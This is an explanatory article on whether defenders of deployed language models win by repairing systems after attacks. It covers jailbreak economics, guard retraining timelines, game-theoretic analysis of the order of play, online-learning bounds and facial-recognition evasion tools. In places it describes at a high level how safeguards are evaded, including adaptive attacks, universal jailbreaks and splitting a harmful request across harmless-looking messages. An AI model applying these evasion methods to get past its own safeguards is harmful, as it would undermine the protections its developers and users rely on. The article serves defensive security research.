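# Defender last-mover advantage and its limits for deployed language models

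## The argument that defenders win by moving last

Defender last-mover advantage is the idea that whoever runs a machine-learning system has an advantage over its attackers, because the operator can still change the system after an attack becomes known. When an attacker finds a way to make the system misbehave, the operator can study the attack and retrain the system so that the attack no longer works. The last mover is the party that can still change its choice after seeing the other's, when the other can no longer reply. The defender is whoever trains or runs the model under attack, even if the attacker has the better cause. For example, if a company identifies strangers from their photographs and a person doctors their own photographs to escape identification, the company is the defender and the person is the attacker.

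Security researchers made a version of this argument before chatbots were in wide use. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) compares a defender who plans ahead, based on a guess about what attackers want, with one who only reacts to attacks. The reactive defender can do about as well, because the attacks reveal which targets the attacker values. Developers of language models now rely on something similar. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its approach as making the system harder to jailbreak, detecting jailbreaks when they occur, and repeatedly improving the defences. Those improvements help only if the developer can still change the defences after an attack, and does so in time.

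### The layers of a deployed model

A deployed language model consists of several layers, and a defender can change some of them far faster than others. The innermost layer is the weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on text. Refusal training, a later round that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, also changes these weights. The next layer is the system prompt, written instructions that the developer places before every conversation. The third layer consists of guards, separate classifiers that screen what users send and what the model writes back. Guards are often smaller models, and the developer can retrain them without changing the model itself. The outermost layer concerns accounts. In a July 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring alongside classifiers and safety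 training. Offline monitoring checks conversations after they happen. Since no user is waiting for a reply, the monitoring models can be larger and slower than the guards.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives unusually exact timings for the inner layers. An update had made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter its users. This was a behavioural fault rather than an attack, but OpenAI repaired it with the same methods that would be used against an attack. It edited the system prompt the night it recognised the problem, then took about 24 hours to restore an older version of the weights. New weights came much more slowly. In the roughly one year since GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI had released five major updates, each with new post-training, the stage that includes refusal training.

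Developers can rebuild a guard faster than the model it protects. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes to create and one to two hours to evaluate, though deploying it sometimes adds days. The company plans on one to ten days for most such adjustments, and on weeks to months for attacks that require a new defence technique. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) give this difference in speed as a reason to use a separate detector. They say that retraining a leading model costs so much that its safety training often lags the newest jailbreaks by months or more. Ordinary software repairs can be fast too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found an attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that worked about half the time, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had fixed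 the flaw within one business day.

This argument assumes a hosted model, which people use through its developer's servers. The weights stay on those servers, so a new safeguard applies to every user as soon as the developer deploys it. If the weights are released ("open weights"), anyone can download, run and alter them, and the developer cannot fix a copy unless its owner chooses to install the fix.

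### Jailbreaks and the cost of stopping them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Piet and colleagues split it into an exploit, the phrasing that gets the model to comply, and a payload, the harmful request itself. If one exploit works with most payloads, the attacker has a universal jailbreak and doesn't need a new exploit for each request. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological or cyber attacks. Many jailbreaks work on far fewer. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early set of safeguards, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four of those people got answers to all eight.

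Two rates describe how well a guard performs. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get the harmful result. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the guard wrongly blocks. A guard typically scores each request, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Changing that threshold to lower one rate tends to raise the other.

A hypothetical service receives 100 attack attempts and 100,000 harmless requests a day, and every attack that passes its guard succeeds. At a lenient setting, the guard stops 90 attacks and blocks 100 harmless requests, for an attack success rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a strict setting, it stops 99 attacks and blocks 2,000 harmless requests, which changes the rates to 1% and 2%. The strict setting therefore stops nine more attacks a day but blocks 1,900 more harmless requests. Because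 harmless requests far outnumber attacks, even a small false positive rate means many annoyed users.

Retraining can work better than shifting the threshold because it may help the guard distinguish the two kinds of request, but it usually has a drawback. Anthropic retrained a guard on machine-written variations of the earlier half of a collection of attacks and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

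### Four premises

The claim that the defender wins by moving last rests on four premises.

1. Order: the defender can change the system after seeing the attack.
2. Time: the defender notices the attack and repairs the system before the attack does intolerable harm.
3. Generalisation: the repair also stops variants of the attack, at a tolerable cost to ordinary users.
4. Reach: the repair arrives at every copy of the model that the attacker can use.

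The defender of any hosted model seems able to move last, but may still not know what change would help. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows a higher rating when an attack exploits a fundamental capability of the model and no near-term fix exists.

Defenders can fix a jailbreak only after they notice it, so the premise about time depends on detection. Anthropic pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. An attacker who finds a jailbreak alone and keeps it secret may escape both. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because the attacker would have to succeed well before everyone who hunts for bounties or posts jailbreaks in public. That judgement depends on how many people are looking and how skilled they are, and it is weaker for an attacker with plenty of money and patience.

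Majumdar and Chavan (2026) point out in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* that blocking one malicious prompt may leave its paraphrases working, and that later changes to a system can weaken protection it already had. A repair therefore has to cover more than the attack that prompted it and keep working after later repairs. A repair to a hosted model reaches every user with almost no extra effort, as long as the weights stay with the provider. Anthropic counts theft of the weights among its threats because a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

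A case from June 2026 involved all four premises. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new guard and brought the model back on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the guard blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

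The order and reach conditions were easily met in that case. The time condition was met by shutting the model down, which ended the exposure but left users without the model for nearly three weeks. Little seems to have been at stake, since Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. There is little evidence on generalisation, because the 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, and an attacker would presumably try a different one next.

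### What counts as winning

People who accept all four premises can still disagree about whether the defender wins, because they mean different things by "wins". In the weakest sense, the defender wins if this particular attack stops working. This requires order and reach, and someone must eventually notice the attack. The defender can win in this sense even if the repair stops no variants of the attack, and regardless of how much harm the attack did first.

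Others use "winning" to mean that attacks become more expensive. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI measures robustness as the estimated cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's own tools. In July 2026, an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58 to develop. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost of finding one at more than $14,000. Winning in this sense depends not only on moving last but also heavily on whether fixes generalise, because if a slight rewording revives an old attack, the next one costs almost nothing, whatever the first one cost. Fixes also need to reach beyond one company's servers, since an attacker whom one model refuses can try a weaker one. The speed of a repair affects the cost of an attack less than its value. Majumdar and Chavan model an attacker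 who weighs the cost of searching against the expected return, and a quick repair lowers that return by shortening the time in which the attacker can use what they found.

A third meaning is that total harm stays below some limit. Anthropic used this meaning in 2025 when it wrote that it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on one day in five to ten, or fewer. It assumed that an amateur trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that keeps failing would be of limited use. This outcome requires all four premises, though faster repairs can partly compensate for poor generalisation. With a limit of one day in ten, the defender can tolerate a new jailbreak of this sort every twenty days if each repair takes two days, or every five days if each takes half a day. Nothing can compensate for a lack of reach,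 because an unrepaired copy is vulnerable every day.

In the strictest sense, defenders win when no attack is left. Majumdar and Chavan work out when repeated repair achieves this. They assume a finite list of N possible attacks and successive rounds of testing, with each attack that is still open having at least a probability ε of being found in each round. They also assume that every discovery leads to a repair that works and that no later update undoes it. After t rounds, the probability that a given attack is still open is then at most (1 − ε)^t, and the probability that any attack on the list is still open is at most N(1 − ε)^t. With a thousand attacks and a one-in-ten chance of discovery per round, the probability that a given attack is still open is below 1% after 44 rounds, and the probability that any attack is still open is below 1% after 110.

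The result depends on the list being finite. The list grows when models accept longer conversations or gain new tools, because these make new attacks possible. If it grows without end and the defender repairs one attack per round, the defender eventually repairs every attack, but at every moment some attack remains open. The defender can thus win in the most modest sense against each attack but never in the most demanding sense, which requires that no attack remain. Winning in that sense takes order, reach, and repairs that together cover everything an attacker could try. It does not require speed, because it ignores harm done along the way. Anthropic considers full robustness to jailbreaks probably impossible for any model.

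### "The attacker moves second"

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, sounds from its title as if it contradicts the argument that defenders win by moving last. The team tried to break 12 published defences for language models with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. The originally reported attack success rate was near zero for most of the defences. With adaptive attacks, it was above 90% for most of the 12.

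The two slogans describe different moments in one sequence. A defender puts up a defence, an attacker studies it and gets through, the defender repairs it, and the attacker studies the repair. Nasr and colleagues measure after the attacker's first reply, which is the right point if nobody is going to update the defence, or if one wants to know what a determined attacker can do before the repair arrives. The last-mover argument concerns the next step, after the repair. Piet and colleagues measured that step on ten months of timestamped prompts and found that retraining a detector weekly cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Neither experiment lets both sides keep adapting, since Nasr and colleagues test fixed defences and Piet and colleagues assume attackers who do not design around the detector.

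One party gets the last move only when the other commits, by making a choice it cannot change afterwards. Once a company has copied a doctored photograph from the web, the person who doctored it cannot alter that copy, and a developer who has released a model's weights cannot recall them. With a hosted model, users keep trying new attacks and the developer keeps retraining guards, so neither is committed and the outcome depends on how fast each can respond to the other.

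## Order of play and speed of adaptation

The attacker and the defender would each rather see the other's choice before making their own. Game theory can measure the advantage of choosing second using only a table of how often each attack gets past each defense and a rule for who chooses first.

### What choosing second is worth

Suppose a company can place one of two guards in front of its language model, and an attacker can choose between two attacks. The table gives hypothetical attack success rates (breach rates).

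| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 10% | 80% |
| Guard B | 70% | 20% |

If the company has to commit first, it installs a guard that it cannot replace, and the attacker studies the guard before choosing an attack. The attacker would use attack 2 against guard A and succeed 80% of the time, or use attack 1 against guard B and succeed 70% of the time. The company can work this out in advance, so it installs guard B, and the breach rate is 70%.

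If the attacker has to commit first, the company sees the attack before it picks a guard. It would answer attack 1 with guard A, for a breach rate of 10%, and attack 2 with guard B, for a breach rate of 20%. The attacker therefore uses attack 2, and the breach rate is 20%. The guards and attacks are the same as before, so the whole difference of 50 percentage points comes from the order.

The general rule is the max-min inequality. Write L(a, d) for the breach rate when the attacker uses attack a and the defender uses guard d. Then:

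max over a of (min over d of L(a, d)) ≤ min over d of (max over a of L(a, d))

On the left, the attacker commits first. The defender answers each attack with the guard that has the lowest breach rate against it, so the attacker chooses the attack for which that lowest rate is highest. On the right, the defender commits first, expecting the attacker to respond to whichever guard is in place with the attack that breaches it most often. The breach rate is never higher when the defender chooses second than when the defender chooses first.

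The proof compares both sides with a single cell of the table, where the attack that the attacker would commit to meets the guard that the defender would commit to (here, attack 2 and guard B). The breach rate in that cell is at least the left side, which is the lowest rate any guard achieves against that attack, and at most the right side, which is the highest rate any attack achieves against that guard. In the example, the left side and the cell are both 20%, and the right side is 70%.

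Choosing second can also give the defender no advantage. If guard B let through only 5% of attack 1, it would beat guard A against both attacks. The company would install guard B and face a 20% breach rate whether it chose first or second. Choosing second helps when the best guard depends on the attack, so it matters most to a defender whose guards are specialised.

A defender who cannot see the attack first can still keep the attack success rate below 70% by choosing a guard at random. Suppose both sides choose at random and in secret, and the company uses guard A with probability p. Attack 1 then succeeds 10p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 60p percent of the time, and attack 2 succeeds 80p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 60p percent of the time. If one rate were higher, the attacker would always use that attack, so the company makes them equal. Solving 70 − 60p = 20 + 60p gives p = 5/12, and both attacks then succeed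 45% of the time.

The attacker reasons the same way. If the attacker uses attack 1 with probability q, the breach rate is 80 − 70q percent against guard A and 20 + 50q percent against guard B. Both rates equal 45% when q = 1/2. Neither side can do better by changing only its own probabilities, so this is a Nash equilibrium. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this kind with finitely many options has such a value. The company could even announce its probability of 5/12 in advance, provided nobody can tell which guard will check a particular request.

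A breach rate of 45% per attempt gives little protection if the attacker needs only one success. If the company picks a guard at random for each attempt, five attempts give the attacker about a 95% chance of at least one breach. Randomising helps most when each attempt is expensive or risky.

### How speed decides the order

No rule makes either side of a hosted model choose first. The order depends on how quickly each side changes what it is doing. Suppose the attacker alternates between the two attacks, switching every 30 days, and the company installs the matching guard 3 days after each switch. When the attacker moves to attack 2, guard A stays in place for 3 days at a breach rate of 80%, and guard B then holds the rate at 20% for 27 days. When the attacker moves back to attack 1, guard B lets through 70% for 3 days, and guard A then lets through 10% for 27 days. The average over the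 60 days is:

(3 × 80 + 27 × 20 + 3 × 70 + 27 × 10) / 60 = 21%

If the company takes 27 days to install the matching guard, the average is:

(27 × 80 + 3 × 20 + 27 × 70 + 3 × 10) / 60 = 69%

The company answers every attack in both cases. When it answers quickly, it does almost as well as if the attacker had committed first (20%), but when it answers slowly, it does almost as badly as if it had committed first itself (70%).

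The average breach rate depends only on the ratio of the two speeds. If the answer takes a fraction f of the time between the attacker's switches, the rate is 15 + 60f percent. Once the answer takes more than half that time, the company would do better to randomise in secret. If it takes more than 27.5 of the 30 days, even installing guard B and never changing it would be better. Faster switching by the attacker raises the rate just as a slower answer does. With a 3-day answer and a switch every 4 days, the average is 60%.

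Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, prove this observation as a theorem. They study models that sort or score people who can change their behaviour to get a better result, as when loan applicants open extra credit cards to raise a credit score. Earlier work treated this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower, the last mover, responds after seeing that move. In that work, the organisation running the model was always the leader and the people it scored were the followers.

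Zrnic and colleagues instead let the organisation choose how often to update. They call it proactive if it updates more slowly than the people it scores, and reactive if it updates faster. They prove that a proactive organisation ends up with the outcome of a game in which it leads, and a reactive one with the outcome of a game in which it follows. The faster side has time to settle on its best reply between any two moves of the slower side. The slower side learns to expect that reply and chooses accordingly, as a leader would.

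In their example, if a spam filter stays in place for many months, spammers do best by writing whatever gets past it now. If the operator retrains the filter every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, nearly all of the week's email will go through retrained versions. The spammers' best choice is then the email that will do best after the filter has adapted to it.

The theorem applies in the limit where one side adapts far faster than the other, and it requires the faster side to find its best reply. It also assumes that the organisation can tell how fast the others adapt and can choose to adapt faster. Zrnic and colleagues consider this realistic for large online platforms, which have plenty of data and computing power.

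Developers of language models can't count on the last-mover advantage in the same way, because their attackers work at more than one speed. An automated attack can revise its prompt within minutes of each refusal, while even a quickly built guard takes hours to create and evaluate, so the attacker moves last within a single session. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) notes that the attacker keeps learning about the defence, while a typical defence retains nothing from the attacks it has met. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which covers instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, reports that some defences that stopped most fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. Over weeks, the developer can move last by retraining on the attacks from earlier sessions faster than attackers find new kinds.

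### An experiment in taking turns

In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) let an attack and a defence adapt to each other in turn and measured the result after each move. The target was an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The attacker could see only the classifier's answers and had up to 5,000 queries to alter an image slightly so that the classifier put it in a chosen wrong category. When a query resembled earlier attack queries, the defence deliberately gave a wrong answer. Both sides tuned their settings by reinforcement learning, which is automated trial and error guided by a reward.

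The team tried attacks that search by making random changes to the image and attacks that estimate the direction in which the classifier is easiest to fool.

| Which side adapted last | Success of the search attack | Success of the direction-estimating attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 7% |
| Attack, against the default defence | 93% | 85% |
| Defence, against the default attack | 0% | 0% |
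| Attack, against the trained and frozen defence | 30% | 2% |
| Defence, against the trained and frozen attack | 0% | 0% |
| Both learning at once | 0–5% | 1–23% |

Whichever side adapted last did better, as the inequality predicts. The swings also became smaller. Adapting to the default defence raised the search attack's success rate from 0% to 93%, but adapting to the trained defence brought it only to 30%. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report that the success rates eventually level off, which they interpret as an equilibrium. The defence had little effect on ordinary users, since accuracy on harmless images stayed within about a third of a percentage point of its original 91.69%.

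The equilibrium isn't always so favourable to the defender. On a set of handwritten digits, the direction-estimating attack still succeeded 36% of the time in the worst case when both sides were learning. The experiment also limits what either side can try. The defence controls only how similar a query must be to known attack queries to count as an attack, and the attacks control a handful of settings. When the trained defence began to withstand the attacks, the researchers gave the attacks additional image transformations, and the 30% includes that help. Real attackers look for such tools themselves, so an equilibrium reached with fixed options may not last.

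### When the two sides' interests are not opposite

Choosing second never hurts in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In other games, a side can prefer to choose first, and sometimes both sides prefer the same order.

Zrnic and colleagues prove this for linear regression, which predicts an outcome, such as a borrower's reliability, as a weighted sum of a person's features. People want high predictions and can shift their features by up to a distance B, while the organisation wants accurate predictions. If the organisation leads, people shift their features as far as they can, so the organisation protects itself by giving all the features less weight. If the people lead, they know the organisation will retrain on whatever they do. A large shift would make it give their features much less weight, so they make smaller shifts.

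With the true weights scaled to length 1 and B = 2, the organisation's avoidable error is 0.4 if it leads and 0.25 if it follows. The average boost to people's predictions is 0.4 if the organisation leads and 0.5 if the people do. People also shift their features only half as far when they lead. Both sides therefore prefer that the people lead. When B is 1 or less, the order makes no difference. The same paper proves that in a similar setting with logistic regression, which sorts people into two classes, neither side does worse when the people lead, and in simulations both sides often did better.

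This result favours the reactive defender, but for a different reason than the zero-sum argument gives. The people being scored hold back because they expect the model to adapt. An attacker who wants a single dangerous answer before the repair arrives has no such reason, so the result fits people who deal with a system repeatedly better than one-off attackers.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on language models are not zero-sum either. In a zero-sum game, an attacker would win by getting the model to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal, but someone who wants working instructions gains nothing from gibberish. The team therefore trained an attacking model and a defending model together, rewarding the attacker for getting harmful requests answered and harmless ones deflected.

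Training attacker and defender together is also a response to the complaint that developers are always behind, because they patch a fixed model only after attackers have exploited it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make this complaint in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They have one model play both roles in a zero-sum game, and prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers safely whatever the input. Paulus and colleagues object to using one model for both roles, because they consider a model unsafe if it can write attacks when asked. Either way, this training takes place before release. It can give the developer a stronger opening move, but if it stops short of the equilibrium, real attackers can still study the finished model and respond.

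A defender may want to move first when deciding how much to spend on defense. Majumdar and Chavan model a defender who first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing them. The attacker sees this spending and then decides how hard to search, and the defender repairs each attack after seeing it. If the spending is high enough, the attacker expects too little return to search at all. A defender can thus benefit from committing early to a fast response, even though it also benefits from waiting to see each attack before choosing a repair.

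### Repeating one mistake against a fixed model

A defender who never changes the model gives up the last move and also, as Goodfellow (2019) points out in *A Research Agenda*, lets attackers find one mistake and use it repeatedly. Robustness tests usually miss this because they draw each input independently, so a classifier can score well in tests and still fail almost every time in use.

His example is an image classifier that is wrong on 2% of ordinary images. An attacker who submits ordinary images at random needs 50 tries on average to find a mistake. If the attacker can submit 10,000 images in total, the remaining 9,950 can all be copies of the one that worked. Counting the first mistake, the classifier is wrong on 9,951 of the 10,000, or 99.51%. In general, if the ordinary error rate is r and the attacker can submit m inputs, the error rate under attack is about (m − 1/r) / m. For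 any r above zero this approaches 100% as m grows.

Better training delays the problem without removing it. Keeping the error rate under this attack to 5% over 10,000 inputs would require the classifier's ordinary error rate to be about one in 10,000, and a longer deployment would require a lower rate. Randomising a fixed model isn't enough either. If the model is wrong more often than right on even one input, the attacker can keep submitting that input and succeed more than half the time.

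Goodfellow concludes that models must keep changing after deployment. His toy example is a classifier that remembers every input and declines to answer if it sees one again. An attacker then gains nothing by resubmitting an input that fooled the model, so the error rate under attack falls back to at most the original 2%. He does not propose this for real use. Two people may innocently submit the same email to a spam filter, and an attacker can slightly alter each copy. The defender could also reject near-copies, but this would presumably block more harmless inputs.

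An attacker who has a copy of the model can defeat the toy defence by privately finding 10,000 different mistakes and submitting each one once, for an error rate of 100%. Goodfellow hopes that better defences will make a copy go out of date, so that someone who once knew everything about the model soon knows little about the version in use. This works only if the defender can change the version the attacker is targeting.

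How easily an attacker can experiment also matters. Someone who tests disguises at a guarded entrance risks arrest with every attempt, while someone who uploads fake images from anonymous accounts to see which ones a detector misses risks almost nothing. Goodfellow suggests limiting how many queries each user can make, so that attackers find weak points more slowly than updates remove them. In the example of the two guards, such a limit lengthens the time between the attacker's switches without changing the defender's repair time.

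*Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware detection, makes a similar case for frequent releases. Malware authors learn what a detector misses by running variants against it, and each new release of the detector makes some of that knowledge obsolete. Small, frequent updates can therefore be worthwhile even if each one barely improves detection. *Whetstones* also argues that the defender learns far faster than the attacker, because the defender can train on stored records in bulk while the attacker has to test each variant live and risk discovery. An attacker who can run the detector privately would avoid much of that disadvantage.

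Goodfellow acknowledges that training updates are unreliable and can often ruin a model, which is why developers usually freeze a model once they have tested it. He is still fairly confident that a successful defence will need models that change, but he doubts that change alone will be enough.

### Whether repair ever ends

Online learning theory can show, in some cases, whether attacks will run out if a defender keeps making repairs. This branch of machine learning theory studies a learner that makes predictions one at a time and finds out after each whether it was right. The learner has a list of candidate rules and knows that one of them is always correct, but not which one.

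Sutherland and Hu (2025), in *Online Learning*, describe a method called halving. For a guard that must block harmful requests and allow harmless ones, it works as follows:

1. For each request, every remaining rule votes to block or allow it, and the guard follows the majority.
2. When the guard finds out what the right answer was, it discards every rule that voted wrongly.

If the guard makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, so it discards at least half of them. With 1,024 candidates, one mistake leaves at most 512, two leave at most 256, and ten leave at most one. That one must be the correct rule, since the guard never discards it, so the guard makes no further mistakes. In general, with N candidates, the guard makes at most log₂ N mistakes. A guard that followed one surviving rule at a time, without a vote, might make up to 1,023 mistakes with the same 1,024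 candidates.

The bound holds for any number of requests in any order, so it applies even if an attacker chooses each request after studying the guard. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) uses this to bound the number of successful attacks on a classifier. The attacker knows the current classifier and can alter inputs in ways the defender has never specified. After each successful attack, the defender sees the altered input and its correct label, and updates the classifier. The total number of successful attacks is then at most the mistake bound of the defender's learning method.

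This is a strong form of the last-mover argument, because the defender does not have to predict the attacks. Montasser and colleagues contrast it with training a model against an attack and then shipping the model. Their guarantee for a shipped model covers only future attacks by the same method, and a better method may do much more damage. They suggest continual updating is practical when the operator can recognise attacks afterwards and either runs the model on its own servers or can send updates to users' devices.

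The bound on mistakes assumes that the defender learns from each one before the next attack. If the repair takes longer, attackers can exploit the same mistake many times. If there were ten possible mistakes and attackers exploited each one 500 times before the defender repaired it, 5,000 attacks would succeed.

The number of candidate rules is also enormous for any modern guard. A small neural network with a million weights, each stored in 16 bits, could in principle implement up to 2^16,000,000 different rules. Halving would then guarantee at most 16 million mistakes, a limit too large to be useful. The guard would also have to consult every rule for each request, which no computer could do. Actual retraining may need far fewer mistakes, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

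Some lists of possible rules put no limit on the guard's mistakes. Suppose a reliable measure of danger gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and the correct rule is to block every request that scores above some unknown cut-off. An attacker can always submit a request that scores halfway between the highest score known to be harmless and the lowest known to be harmful. Whether the guard blocks or allows it, some cut-off that fits everything seen so far makes that decision wrong. In the worst case the guard is wrong every time, even though the gap between the two known scores halves with each mistake. Sutherland and Hu use this example to show that a problem can be easy to learn from random examples but impossible to finish learning from examples chosen by an adversary. If scores are rounded so that only 1,024 cut-offs are possible, the limit is again ten mistakes.

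The most demanding assumption is that the list contains a correct rule. It fails, for example, when a guard checks each message separately and an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless. Other people send the same messages for ordinary reasons, and no rule applied to one message at a time can block the attacker without also blocking them. The guard therefore eventually discards every rule on its list, and the bound of ten no longer applies.

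The defender can then draw up a longer list, for example of rules that apply to whole conversations. Even with a million rules on the list, the defender makes at most 19 mistakes. But the count starts again with the new list, and again each time attackers invent something the current list cannot handle. Each round of repair may be short, but there is no limit to the number of rounds. Majumdar and Chavan cite a proof that every fixed set of guardrails misses some attack, which fits their own result that a defender facing an endlessly growing list of attacks is never finished.

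A list doesn't help when the same words could come from a student or from someone planning an attack, because a guard that sees only the words has to treat both the same way. A defender in this position can still learn to do nearly as well as the best fixed strategy. The shortfall, called regret, is the defender's total loss minus the loss that the best fixed strategy would have had over the same period. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) gives a method whose expected regret against changing attackers grows in proportion to √T over T rounds, and proves that no method can achieve slower growth in its model. At this rate, a hundred times as many rounds brings ten times as much total regret, so regret per round falls to a tenth.

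A defender can have low regret even when many attacks succeed. In the example with two guards, an attacker who picks between the attacks by tossing a coin succeeds 45% of the time against either guard and against any mixture of them, so a defender could have no regret at that success rate. To lower that rate, the defender would need either to see each attack before choosing the guard or to have a guard that neither attack can beat so often.

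## Facial recognition: attacks that cannot be changed once made

Since 2020, free tools have let people alter their photographs before posting them online, so that facial recognition systems built from those photographs fail to recognise the people in them. Companies such as Clearview AI build these systems by copying ("scraping") billions of photographs from the web. The company is the defender here, so any last-mover advantage favours surveillance. It is unusually clear which side moves last, because the company can change its recogniser at any time, including after it has copied a photograph and the user can no longer alter that copy.

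### How the altered photographs work

A facial recognition system compares each new photograph, or probe, with a gallery of photographs of named people. A neural network called a feature extractor turns each face into a list of numbers, its features. Photographs of the same person should have similar features, so the system names the person whose gallery photograph has the features closest to the probe's. Users can alter many of the gallery photographs, because these often come from their own social media accounts, but they have no control over the probes, which may come from a security camera or a stalker's phone.

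*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that alters a photograph too slightly for people to notice, but enough to shift the features a recogniser extracts from it towards those of someone else. A recogniser trained on such photographs links the user's name to the wrong features, so it matches an unaltered photograph of the user to another person. The team uploaded 50 altered photographs of one co-author to recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. With the stronger of two kinds of alteration, none of the services recognised the co-author in any of 32 unaltered photographs. Blurring the altered photographs or adding noise to them did not restore recognition.

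The protection was weaker when the company also had unaltered photographs of the user. In a separate test, it worked less than 39% of the time once more than 15% of the user's photographs were unaltered. Shan and colleagues also warned that a later technique might overcome the alterations and expose every photograph people had already protected.

In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) criticised the commercial tests of Fawkes for using a gallery of only 50 images. Their own tool, LowKey, alters a photograph to push its features as far as possible from the original's, with a penalty for visible changes. It does this for four feature extractors at once, in the hope that the result will also fool other extractors. The team altered the gallery photographs of 100 people in a much larger collection and measured how often two commercial services still recognised those people.

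| Gallery photographs | Amazon, closest match | Amazon, 50 closest matches | Microsoft, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Altered with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

LowKey protected photographs almost completely, but only against the recognisers Amazon and Microsoft were running at the time. Users need a posted photograph to keep fooling the recognisers that companies run for years afterwards.

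### One round or many

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argue that tests of tools that alter photographs to defeat facial recognition assumed the wrong game. The tests assumed a single round, in which the user alters a set of photographs and the trainer builds a recogniser from them. The user wins if the altered photographs still look like the originals and the recogniser misidentifies an unaltered photograph of the user.

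In the many-round game, the user posts new photographs in every round, and the trainer can use everything collected so far. Both sides can change their methods between rounds. Suppose that in round 10 the trainer discovers a training method that resists every alteration used up to round 6. The trainer can build the recogniser from the photographs of rounds 1 to 6. A better alteration in round 11 does not help the user, because the trainer doesn't need the photographs from that round.

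The max-min inequality for two guards and two attacks applies here, with one change. Write L(a, d) for the share of probes that the recogniser gets wrong when the user has used alteration a and the trainer uses method d. The user chooses a once. At time t, the trainer can choose any method in the set D(t) of methods known by then, and the best achievable error rate is:

min over d in D(t) of L(a, d)

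The set D(t) grows as researchers publish new methods, and the trainer can always go back to an old one. The minimum over a growing set can never rise, so the protection of a photograph that the trainer already has cannot improve over time.

A trainer can find a better method in two ways. An adaptive trainer studies the users' tool and trains against it, while an oblivious trainer knows nothing about the tool and waits for better recognisers.

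### What happened when the trainer moved last

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both kinds of trainer on FaceScrub, which has more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. They treated 70% of each person's photographs as posted online and kept the other 30% as probes. In each trial, one person altered all their online photographs with the strongest setting of Fawkes or LowKey. They repeated each experiment 20 times with a different person in that role and averaged the results.

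The tools worked against an ordinary recogniser, which misidentified people 55% to 77% of the time if they had altered their photographs and 8% of the time if they had not.

The adaptive trainer took photographs of 265 of the celebrities, ran many of them through the same tools that users had, and taught the recogniser to give the original and altered versions the same name. The recogniser then made no more mistakes on people who had altered their photographs than on the average person. Its training had not included those people's alterations, so the fix also worked for users it was not trained on.

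With the same access to the tools, the team trained a detector of altered photographs on 25 people and tested it on 20 others. It found 99.8% of the altered photographs, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were altered. A trainer can use such a detector to throw out the altered photographs and keep any unaltered ones of the same person. A detector trained only on Fawkes found 99.8% of LowKey's alterations, but one trained only on LowKey found 43.9% of Fawkes's. A trainer who has never seen a user's tool may therefore miss many of its alterations.

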